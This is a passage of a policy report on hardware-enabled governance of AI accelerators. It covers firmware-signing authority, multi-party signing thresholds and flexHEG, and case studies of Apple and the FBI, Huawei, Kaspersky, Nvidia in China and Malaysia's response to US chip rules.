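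As with the two guarantee processors, either bloc could stop the accelerators by rigging its own checker to disagree with the other. A second checker would also make accidental failures more common. If one checker in 1,000 breaks each year, 5,000 accelerators would have about five failures a year with one checker each and about ten with two.

A dishonest packaging company could also add a connection that bypasses both checkers when it assembles the parts. Representatives of both blocs could watch the assembly and take samples. Package wiring is much coarser than chip wiring, so inspecting it should be easier than searching for altered transistors.

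Malaysia belongs to neither bloc in this example. The operator in Kuala Lumpur could rely on the Americans and the Chinese not to conspire against it, which is probably safer than trusting either one alone. It could also ask for a third checker from a factory its government chooses, but then a third party could stop its accelerators.

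## Legal cases and incidents: the power to sign firmware updates

Even if the checkers came from two rival factories, anyone who could sign new firmware for them could change what they do. The operator in Kuala Lumpur might read every line of version 5, rebuild it and find nothing wrong, then receive a version 6 that copies its data or stops its chips. A government that can make the update authority sign such a version has exceptional access, even if nobody designed a backdoor. In 2016 the American government tried to compel Apple to sign modified software for an iPhone.

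### Apple and the FBI

On 2 December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of them had used. The FBI had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, his county government employer, but could not read the encrypted contents. Prosecutors told the court in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2016) that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help and had declined to do so voluntarily.

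On 16 February 2016 Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to assist. The text of the order, which the U.S. Department of Justice published, required software that would do three things:

- bypass the auto-erase function, which could wipe the phone after ten wrong passcodes
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of typing them
- add no delay between attempts beyond what the hardware imposed

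Apple's security guide put the hardware delay at about 80 milliseconds. If the passcode had four digits, trying every possibility would take

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes.

The main obstacle was getting the software signed, not writing it. Open-source programs already did the same things on older iPhones, and engineers could have updated them. But an iPhone runs only code that Apple has signed, so even the county, which owned the phone, could not change its software. Emptywheel's *DOJ's Clear Threat to Go After Apple's Source Code* (2016) quotes prosecutors' argument that Apple "has ensured that its assistance is necessary by requiring its electronic signature".

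Apple objected that compliance would weaken the security of all iPhones and set an open-ended precedent for judges to make demands of private companies, according to Fortune (2016). The government thought the risk to other customers was small because the file would contain the phone's unique identifier, and changing the identifier to use the file on another phone would invalidate Apple's signature. That is a good answer to the concern about a leaked file but not to the one about precedent, because another court could order Apple to make another file.

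Prosecutors answered Apple on 10 March in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016). They said that Apple could keep the new code in its possession and already protected its source code and electronic signature well. In a footnote, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Another FBI Filing on the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, they added that the FBI could not modify the phone's software without "the source code and Apple's private electronic signature". The government had not demanded these because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable", but it offered the option as a way to save Apple's programmers some work. Schneier read this as a threat and compared it to the FBI's demand for a master key from Lavabit, an email company.

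Techdirt's *How Apple Could Lose By Winning* (2016) pointed out that the government could instead write the software itself and compel Apple only to sign it. The FBI lacked both the source code and the signature, but a government that wanted to alter an open root of trust would already have the source. It could write its own version and ask the vendor only for a signature, which takes a computer a fraction of a second to produce. The vendor could hardly call that a heavy burden, though it could still object to what the signature would permit.

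The court never decided the question. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone (Choi, 2017). A week later it reported that it had accessed the phone without Apple's help. Pym then cancelled her order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016).

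In a New York drugs case, Judge James Orenstein refused to make Apple bypass a passcode. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* dates his ruling to 29 February 2016. The government dropped its attempt to reverse the ruling after somebody supplied the passcode. Two judges of the same junior rank had therefore reached opposite results, and no higher court settled the matter.

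### Britain's notices to Apple

British ministers have a more direct power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. They can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to be able to give the authorities access to data, if necessary by removing encryption it applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal that it exists without the minister's permission.

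The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice the month before. It reportedly covered the encrypted backups of users worldwide, including those with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature under which only the user holds the keys. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain and challenged the notice before a tribunal. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

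In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users. The Home Office does not normally confirm or deny individual notices, and Apple is not free to discuss them fully, so outsiders cannot reliably tell whether the second notice is still in force.

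These notices concerned backups, not firmware, but they show chip buyers that a company may be unable to tell its customers about an order. Apple could respond by withdrawing a feature, but a chip vendor has no equally simple way to give up its power to sign firmware for accelerators already running in Kuala Lumpur.

### Which laws could reach a chip vendor

The FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets American federal courts issue orders that support their existing powers. When the Supreme Court applied the act to a telephone company in 1977, it considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order burdened it, and whether investigators needed its help. If a vendor's chips accept only its own signature, a court would probably find that investigators need the vendor's help. However, the court would first need a valid case for the order to support, and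 a warrant to search a computer in Malaysia would raise further objections.

Export law looks like an easier way to get an update signed. The US Commerce Department can attach conditions to export licences, and under the Chip Security Act it would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips. The department would not need to seize a signing key, because a vendor that wants permission to sell future chips has a strong reason to sign the update the department wants for current ones.

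Other countries could make demands too. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets officials require technical help from companies that supply electronic components or software for use in the country. Officials may not require a "systemic weakness", but an update aimed at one customer might not count as one. Britain's notices apply to telecommunications operators, which probably excludes a vendor that only sells chips but might include one that also runs a cloud service for them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, which would give American officials the same reason to distrust a Chinese signer that Chinese officials have to distrust an American one.

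### When attackers obtain the signature

A court order at least requires the signer's cooperation. Attackers have repeatedly managed without it.

Flame, a spying program found mainly in Iran and neighbouring countries, used a Microsoft signature that the attackers forged without stealing Microsoft's private key. A Microsoft licensing service still signed certificates using MD5, an old hash function for which researchers had learned to make two files with the same hash. The attackers prepared a harmless certificate and a dangerous one with matching hashes, had Microsoft sign the harmless one, and copied the signature to the other. Flame could then pose as Windows Update to other computers on the same network.

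The attackers who targeted ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, used the company's real certificates and official update servers to distribute an altered program. Many owners received it, but it attacked only computers whose network card addresses were on a built-in list of about 600.

At SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, attackers broke into the system that compiled the company's product. Their program swapped one source file for another during each build and then restored the original. SolarWinds itself then signed the altered product. Anyone who reviewed the stored source would have found it clean, but a reproducible build on an independent machine would have produced a file that differed from the signed one.

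A group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia in February 2022 and published two of its certificates for signing Windows drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware.

| Case | Scale | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Flame | About 1,000 computers, by Kaspersky's estimate | At least two years, until May 2012 |
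| ASUS | 57,000 of Kaspersky's own users, and perhaps a million computers in all | About seven months, until January 2019 |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers installed it; attackers went further into about 100 companies and nine US agencies | About nine months, until December 2020 |
| Nvidia certificates | No reliable count | Days after the leak |

The Nvidia certificates were for drivers on a host computer. There is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the keys for firmware inside the GPUs, so the incident does not show that anyone could have reprogrammed an accelerator. But the thieves also demanded that Nvidia remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining in some of its graphics cards. That limit resembled governance firmware because it used the vendor's signature to stop owners from doing something with hardware they had bought. Nvidia had already accidentally disabled the limit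 on one model in March 2021 by releasing a validly signed test driver. A government that relied on a vendor's signature would also be relying on the vendor not to sign software that disables the controls by mistake.

### What each remedy costs

The most direct protection for an owner is a second signature made with its own key, which Caliptra can require. This might have stopped the SolarWinds attackers at any customer that insisted on rebuilding the software before signing it. However, the owner must guard its key and review every update, and a government can no longer count on the update being installed.

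Chips that refuse unlogged firmware would make a secret order hard to hide, but they would still accept an openly ordered update. A waiting period would give the log's monitors time to act. If chips installed an update only 14 days after it appeared in the log, reviewers could rebuild it first, and the operator in Kuala Lumpur could move sensitive work elsewhere if they found something suspicious. Attackers could use the same 14 days to compare the new version with the old one, find the vulnerability that the update repairs, and exploit it on every chip still waiting. An exception for emergencies would let urgent repairs through sooner, but a government could use it to rush through a malicious update.

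Forbidding updates that single out one device might achieve little. Designers could leave the device's identity out of the update format and keep the serial number away from the firmware. But in the ASUS attack, every computer received the same program, and the program itself looked for its targets. A chip that signs location reports must also have some kind of identity, which its firmware could probably find. The rule would also remove a safeguard. In the Apple case, the identifier in the FBI's file protected everyone else's phone, and without it Apple would have had to sign a file that worked on all of them. A court might be more reluctant to order such a file, but a leak would do much more damage.

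Courts and thieves cannot change code in read-only memory, but nobody can repair flaws in it either, such as the Caliptra flaw disclosed in August 2026. Read-only memory therefore suits a few simple rules, such as how to check signatures, better than a location program or a test for forbidden training runs.

### Five signers in five countries

Several parties can share the power to sign, so that no single court or thief can use it. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for this, in which the chip stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. The chip hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures that came with it, ignoring those from unlisted signers and repeat signatures from the same signer. It accepts the firmware as soon as it has counted enough valid signatures.

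Clipper also divided power, since investigators needed half of a key from each of two escrow agents. But both agents were American federal agencies, so the division gave foreign customers no protection.

Suppose that firmware updates for the accelerators in Kuala Lumpur need signatures from three of five bodies, in the United States, China, Malaysia, Brazil and Switzerland. If an American court compels the American body to sign an update and the US government persuades the Swiss body to sign it too, the update has only two signatures and the chips reject it. Now suppose that researchers find a bug that lets anyone replace the location program. The American and Malaysian bodies sign the fix at once, but the Chinese body suspects a trick, the Brazilian body wants a trade concession, and the Swiss body is waiting for legal advice. The fix also has only two signatures, so the chips reject it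 and the bug remains.

Changing the number of signatures moves the risk from one side to the other. Suppose that each body has a 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure to sign a malicious update, and the same chance of failing to sign an urgent repair. If the five act independently, the chance that at least three give in is

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or 0.86 percent. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

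| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a repair | Chance of a malicious update | Chance of a blocked repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five bodies to sign an update looks like a sensible balance, but only if the bodies are independent. Three close allies might all sign because one of them asked, and a single crisis could lead three rivals to refuse at once. The choice of countries therefore matters at least as much as the number.

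Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different changes. Replacing the whole firmware might need a large majority of signers, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer. An update could also change who the signers are, which would be useful if a country left the agreement. But any group large enough to pass such an update could also use it to remove all the other signers.

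A signer may need to prove that it has not secretly signed something. Producing a signature proves that it exists, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving no secret signature exists would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the private key.

### If the owner can say no

None of these arrangements settles whether the operator must install an update once the right people have signed it. If version 6 tightens the limit on training runs, an operator that may refuse updates can keep version 5 and ignore the new limit. If the operator must install the update, whoever controls the signatures controls the chip, and the operator can read the source to see what is happening but can't do anything about it.

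Petrie and Aarne argue that voluntary updates are good enough when a chip only makes reports. An attestation includes the firmware version, so the other side can see that the operator has refused an update and respond, for example with an inspection or a halt in deliveries. Voluntary updates don't work for a chip that is meant to enforce the latest rules by itself.

Letting states refuse updates, provided others can see the refusal, also has weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that delays an update on its own chips until its rivals have installed theirs, so that it operates under looser rules for a while. A state could also send chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit, which would explain why they weren't reporting their firmware version.

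A licensor can make firmware updates compulsory if the chip needs a licence that expires. Each licence states the oldest firmware version it permits. If version 6 is the minimum, a chip with version 5 stops when its current licence runs out. With a three-month licence, the owner can put off the update for up to three months. A shorter licence reduces this delay but gives the licensor more frequent opportunities to stop the chip. If the chip measures time by counting its own cycles instead of using a secure clock, the owner might also try to save running time for later by leaving the chip idle.

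### How flexHEG divides the power

In the talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG idea and is known as Davidad, proposes splitting control according to what an update can affect. Whatever firmware anyone installs later, the owner should be able to rely on confidentiality (nobody else can read the owner's data) and integrity (nobody can tamper with it). The governing authority gets power over availability (whether the owner can run a computation when it wants to), so the authority can stop a forbidden computation but cannot spy on a permitted one.

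Davidad would let the authority use this power only through policies that the public can see, and he rules out a "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work. He wants the authority to be able to update policies perhaps every 10 minutes so it could respond to an AI emergency. The rules for making policy could also change, so one country or a small group could start the scheme and others could join without new hardware.

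*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early version of the plan, already proposed that several parties sign the firmware and that periodic broadcasts renew it. Broadcasts suit a one-way link, which physically lets data enter the data centre but not leave. Even malicious firmware could not send the operator's data abroad over such a link. Davidad suggests checking location in the same way, with signed signals from satellites. The chip would use them to check whether it was in a permitted place, without reporting to anyone.

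The operator in Kuala Lumpur would no longer have to fear that the chip would reveal where it is, because it would never report its location. But the operator would have to fear that the chip would stop working, since that is its only possible response to being in a place that isn't permitted. A faulty antenna or an error in the list of permitted places might also make it stop.

In the procedure Aarne and Petrie describe, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, and then the chip locks. A majority can extend the current version, so that no single approver can lock the chips by refusing to sign.

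### Objections to the flexHEG rules

Two of three approvers could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which might prevent conflicting signatures, but they leave the details to further research.

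Ordinary voting would avoid some of these problems, but a group of states could then outvote a rival and, for example, slow down a type of chip that only the rival uses. A major state would therefore probably insist on a veto. But if a state with a veto found a way around the rules on its own chips, it could block every repair and leave its rivals bound by rules it no longer followed.

Davidad also wanted early rules to limit later ones. Such general limits are hard to put into code, but Aarne and Petrie consider a simpler ratchet that only allows rules to become more permissive. Owners would have little to fear from later updates, but the authority could never tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

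The designers could also guarantee a minimum amount of computation that no update may take away, such as any work on a sufficiently small cluster. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. But if a flaw in this permanent part let owners run more than intended, the authority could not repair it unless the owners cooperated. Choosing the minimum would also be difficult, because a generous one would weaken the rules and a tiny one would be little use to owners.

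Making policies public also has limits. Davidad allows them to include some confidential data, such as material for testing models, so the operator might not be able to read everything that could stop its chips. A 10-minute update cycle would also leave almost no time for review. With the 14-day wait discussed earlier, 2,016 updates would be pending at any moment. The designers would have to let only slow, reviewed updates change the program and limit fast updates to choosing among responses that reviewers had already approved.

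Licences tied to individual chips are the most open to abuse, because a government could withhold them from an unpopular customer. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect the operator in Kuala Lumpur well, but would also let one friendly government keep a smuggler's chips running.

They also ask whether states would do better with chips that only report or with chips that enforce rules, and they use a simple game to compare the two. Each of two rivals can keep to an agreement, which is worth 1, or break it and race to develop AI. Winning the race is worth *U*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe and *w* is the first cheater's chance of winning when there is none, cheating does not pay as long as

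*U* × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1

With *U* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 percent, *w* must be below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. These inputs are guesses, and the model makes defeat by a rival as bad as a catastrophe, which probably makes agreements look more stable than they are. But the model explains why the paper leans towards chips that only report. With those chips, if one side cheats, the other can stop complying the same day, so the cheater gains little. If the chips enforce the rules, the honest side must first find a way to free its own chips, and *w* rises in the meantime.

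## The record of reactions: whether inspection has won over foreign states and users

A government can read all of a foreign supplier's source code and still refuse to buy from it. Britain inspected equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, for ten years and then banned it from British 5G networks. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, let officials and customers read its code, but the United States still banned its products. No vendor seems to have offered a foreign government comparable access to the firmware of a leading AI accelerator, so these two cases are among the best guides to how a state might respond.

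### Britain reads Huawei's code

In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff had British security clearances and took technical direction from British intelligence. They could read Huawei's source code. From 2014 an oversight board of British officials, network operators and Huawei executives reported on their work each year. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* says auditors from Ernst & Young found no major concern about the centre's independence, even though Huawei paid the staff.

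Reproducible builds would have solved one of the centre's main difficulties. Its staff could read the source but could not show that British networks were running software compiled from it. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the official aim for the centre to "routinely show equivalence" between the installed software and a binary built from the source it held. Huawei used old build tools, some of which gave different output each time. It also tracked third-party code poorly. One product for mobile phone masts contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, the encryption library, so a reviewer who found a flaw in one version would have had many copies to trace.

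The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, published in 2018, gave "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report*, published a year later, expressed just as much doubt about the long term. The law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), quotes the second report's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and adds that the board did not attribute them to Chinese state interference.

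Huawei (2019) overstated the report's findings when it responded that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. The board had only declined to blame the Chinese state for the defects, and the centre could not have ruled out a backdoor in the installed software without matching that software to source code it had read.

HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) noted Huawei's progress in matching its binaries to their source code but found no overall improvement in its software quality during 2020. A supplier can evidently learn to prove that its binaries come from its source code even if that code remains poor.

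None of these findings led directly to the ban. In January 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still believed it could manage the risk from Huawei's access equipment, which connects customers to the network. The government planned to keep Huawei out of the network's core and limit its market share to 35 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Then, on 15 May 2020, the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from using American technology or software to make important products. Dowden (2020), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *2020 Statement on Huawei* that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of Huawei's future 5G equipment because of uncertainty about the company's supply chain. The UK government decided that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove what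 they had by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*).

Huawei would have had to rebuild its products around unfamiliar chips, and the centre would have had to study them from scratch. Politics probably mattered too. The Council on Foreign Relations counts the sanctions as one of two factors behind the change, and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March.

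Inspection did give British officials grounds to accept Huawei's equipment in some parts of the network and not others, which may have kept the company in the market for several extra years. But the arrangement relied on the products staying much the same. If a change in American export rules forced an accelerator vendor to replace a component, the data centre in Kuala Lumpur could receive a different chip from the one its reviewers had studied.

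### Kaspersky's transparency centres

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. The press soon reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky replied that its program had worked as it should, collecting the files because they contained malware, and that the company had deleted them.

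Kaspersky then began opening what it called transparency centres, starting in Zurich in 2018. It opened another in Cyberjaya, Malaysia, in 2019. Government officials and business customers could read the source code of its main products, its updates and its malware detection rules. They could also compile the source and compare the result with the software Kaspersky distributed. The company also moved some customers' data to Switzerland. On paper, this inspection arrangement was better than the one Britain had with Huawei, because visitors could check from the start whether the binary matched the source.

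The US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky's antivirus products in June 2024. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. The department's reasons were that Russia had legal power over the company, that the software gave Kaspersky access to customers' data, and that Kaspersky could use its control of updates to install malware or withhold protection. The department considered the safeguards Kaspersky proposed but decided that only a ban would be enough. Kaspersky complained that the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns instead of an evaluation of its products.

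Kaspersky was largely right about that, but an evaluation would not have resolved the department's objection. An antivirus program can read almost everything on a computer, and it receives new detection rules many times a day. Reviewers could not approve in advance what a Russian court or ministry might force the company to send.

### Refusals that a code review could not have changed

Other governments have also refused suppliers without claiming to have found flaws in their code. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 because a foreign government might give the supplier orders that conflicted with Australian law. The Netherlands applied similar reasoning to an American company. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* reports that the Dutch government blocked Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch firm whose servers support the national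 digital identity system, and confirmed the decision in October 2026. The Dutch were worried about what American ownership might make possible, although there is no public evidence that American authorities had sought the data.

| Decision | Inspection on offer | Main stated ground | Could better code have answered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British board gives limited assurance on Huawei, 2018–2019 | Source code, at a dedicated centre | Poor engineering and builds that could not be matched | Largely |
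| Australia excludes Huawei from 5G, 2018 | Huawei had earlier proposed an evaluation centre | Possible orders from a foreign government | No |
| Britain bans Huawei from 5G, 2020 | Source code, at a dedicated centre | Uncertain chip supply after American sanctions | No |
| United States bans Kaspersky, 2024 | Source code, updates and rebuilding | Russian jurisdiction and control of updates | No |
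| Netherlands blocks sale of Solvinity, confirmed in 2026 | None reported | American ownership | No |

Only the British board's complaints were based on code, and they did not lead to a ban. These few cases may exaggerate the problem, because a government that inspects a product and quietly buys it gets no press coverage. But they suggest that governments care more about who can sign the next update than about what the current version contains.

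Sharing authority over updates with a foreign state might therefore reassure it more than publication alone. Neither Huawei nor Kaspersky let a foreign government veto updates to equipment already in use, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a veto would have been enough.

### Instruments that rivals have to share

Nuclear arms control is a different kind of example because neither side is the other's customer. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector could measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about its design. Engineers have therefore proposed a device called an information barrier, which takes the measurement, keeps it hidden and shows only a green or red light.

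The host country fears that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that it will pass a fake as genuine. These fears correspond to the two hidden functions, spying and cheating, that the flexHEG's designers want outsiders to be able to rule out.

Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier together in 2007, using simple parts that both sides could examine. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency had worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002. These projects produced prototypes and much cooperation between technical experts, but no treaty seems to have put an information barrier into regular use on warheads. Rivals have instead relied on simpler instruments. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and the host could examine the detectors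 when they arrived.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) describes a prototype information barrier that two arms-control researchers, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. They chose an old processor because nobody designing a chip in 1975 would have hidden a function in it to falsify a warhead inspection decades later. Both sides can also buy old 6502s from many sources, so neither has to accept the other's supply.

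The 6502 is much easier to inspect than a modern chip. It has only a few thousand transistors, and its smallest features are about 8 micrometres across, roughly 15 times the size of the finest detail Huang's infrared method could resolve. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs. An old package could still contain a modern counterfeit, so inspectors would need to open some samples, but they would know exactly what circuit to expect.

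A 6502 could not do the main job of a flexHEG's interlock. It handles one byte at a time and runs at about a million cycles a second. An H100's connection to the wider network carries 128 gigabytes a second, so for every cycle the processor would face

128,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 128,000 bytes

Such a processor might instead handle slow decisions, such as counting the approvals for a rule change. The broader idea of using the oldest and simplest chip that can do the job also supports making a checker on a 65 nm process.

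Kütt and Glaser have shown that the device can be built, but they have not shown that a nuclear state would accept it, and nobody has used it on a warhead. Experience in arms control suggests that rival engineers can agree on a design, but it offers much less evidence about whether their governments will rely on one.

### China questions Nvidia about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the alleged risk of backdoors in the H20, an accelerator designed for China to stay within American export limits. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and asked Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and submit documents. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links China's questions to the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress had introduced in May.

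Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its "No backdoors" statement of 5 August cited Clipper as a reason not to build them. *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, had called for "convincing security proofs", but Nvidia does not seem to have publicly offered to let Chinese experts examine the firmware. The dispute therefore does not show whether inspection would have satisfied China.

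It is also hard to tell how much the security concern mattered. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. But the *Financial Times* reported that officials had taken offence at remarks by the US commerce secretary about selling China inferior chips. China was also trying to expand its own chip production, and according to Transformer it reportedly planned to triple output the next year. A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips has reason to raise suspicions about foreign ones, whether or not it believes them.

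China continued to restrict purchases of Nvidia chips after the H20 dispute. Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, a Romanian report based on the Associated Press, says Nvidia told regulators in August 2026 that these restrictions had limited its sales of the more powerful H200 in China to a small quantity. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November. According to Eastland, it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, so China had not rejected its products completely.

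China's official complaints in late 2026 were more about American power than firmware. *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, in the state-run Global Times, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called the export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", a complaint that publishing source code would not address.

### Malaysia and the cloud companies

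The reactions in Malaysia are the closest to the imagined case of the data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia and several other countries. It also covers data centres in any country that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from countries that may not buy the chips. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* says Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, announced 11 days later, will help apply this rule.

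Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the American rules, "We will comply". The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that data-centre and cloud projects accounted for more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the restrictions could reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

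On 1 December, the day after Nvidia's announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). His ministry was also preparing its own rules to make data centres declare GPUs covered by the American controls (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*). In these statements, the ministers wanted to know where the chips were and who used them, much as the Americans did, but they did not ask to inspect any code.

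International Computer Concepts, an American seller of computer systems with a hub in Malaysia, was one of the few companies to comment. Its vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, worried that the American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and slow business with honest customers. But he told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to use the tool helped his customers get approval for GPUs, "we're going to do it". He cared about getting the chips delivered and did not mention that the tool's agent was open source.

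The Indian press showed more anxiety. In *'Kill switch'*, an opinion column published a week before Nvidia's announcement, Sharma (2026) warned that a foreign manufacturer might have to switch off chips in a defence system. Sharma also acknowledged that there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had disabled chips over an export violation.

China's government does not seem to have responded prominently to the Fleet Intelligence requirement by early December. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, cautioned readers against seeing the tool as a built-in tracker or off-switch. It was more careful than some of the Western and Indian commentary, but it came from a technology outlet, so it is weak evidence of the official view.

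These reactions came within days of the announcement, and the companies that will have to install the tool had said little in public. The Malaysian government's agreement does not necessarily mean that it trusts the tool. Malaysia has no equally good alternative supplier, so its government might have agreed to a closed tool just as quickly.

### Is the Chip Security Act another Clipper?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American group that opposes the Chip Security Act, presents Clipper as a warning against deliberately weakening technology for the government's benefit. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, makes the same comparison in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, which is better evidence of Beijing's position than of the bill's contents. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, supports the bill and considers the comparison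 misguided.

The flaw that Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in Clipper let users escape the government's access, but it did not help anyone listen to other people's calls. The equivalent for AI chips would be an owner who fools the location check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gets this important point wrong when it writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Its wider concern is still reasonable, because any added mechanism can have bugs. It points out that the same chips go into American military and government systems, where an attacker who broke the mechanism might learn their locations.

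Both sides also overstate what the bill says about kill switches. The Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring one. A vendor could still add a kill switch, and the Commerce Department might be able to ask for one under other powers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concludes that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, and CGTN says the bill includes "provisions for a remote kill switch". But the passage the Center cites, from the 2025 Senate version, would only require officials to study ways to modify the functions of smuggled chips.

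Opponents have a better case when they worry about later legislation. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has said he will propose a stricter one in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. The article notes that the current bill would reveal only where chips are, without disabling them.

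The Action Fund lists three differences from Clipper. One is that Clipper required new hardware, whereas vendors could add location checks to existing chips with a software update. This seems to be true of the delay-based method. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could do what the bill asks, but they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. A software update is also not obviously more reassuring to a foreign buyer, because it can reach accelerators already installed in a data centre, whereas people who disliked Clipper could avoid it by not buying the telephone.

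The Action Fund also says that location software could not read a customer's data, whereas Clipper existed to let the government read communications. The purposes do differ, since measuring distance does not require access to the customer's models. However, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, writes in DQIndia that a later version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what customers run.

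Finally, the Action Fund contrasts Clipper's secret algorithm with a process it calls transparent and company-controlled. Companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. Reports to Congress would be unclassified. This is more open than Clipper, but the published passages of the bill do not require vendors to release their firmware, so the code could remain secret even if the process is open. Company control might reassure American customers who distrust Washington, but a foreign government would notice that the company is subject to American law. The United States raised the same objection to Kaspersky's position under Russian law.

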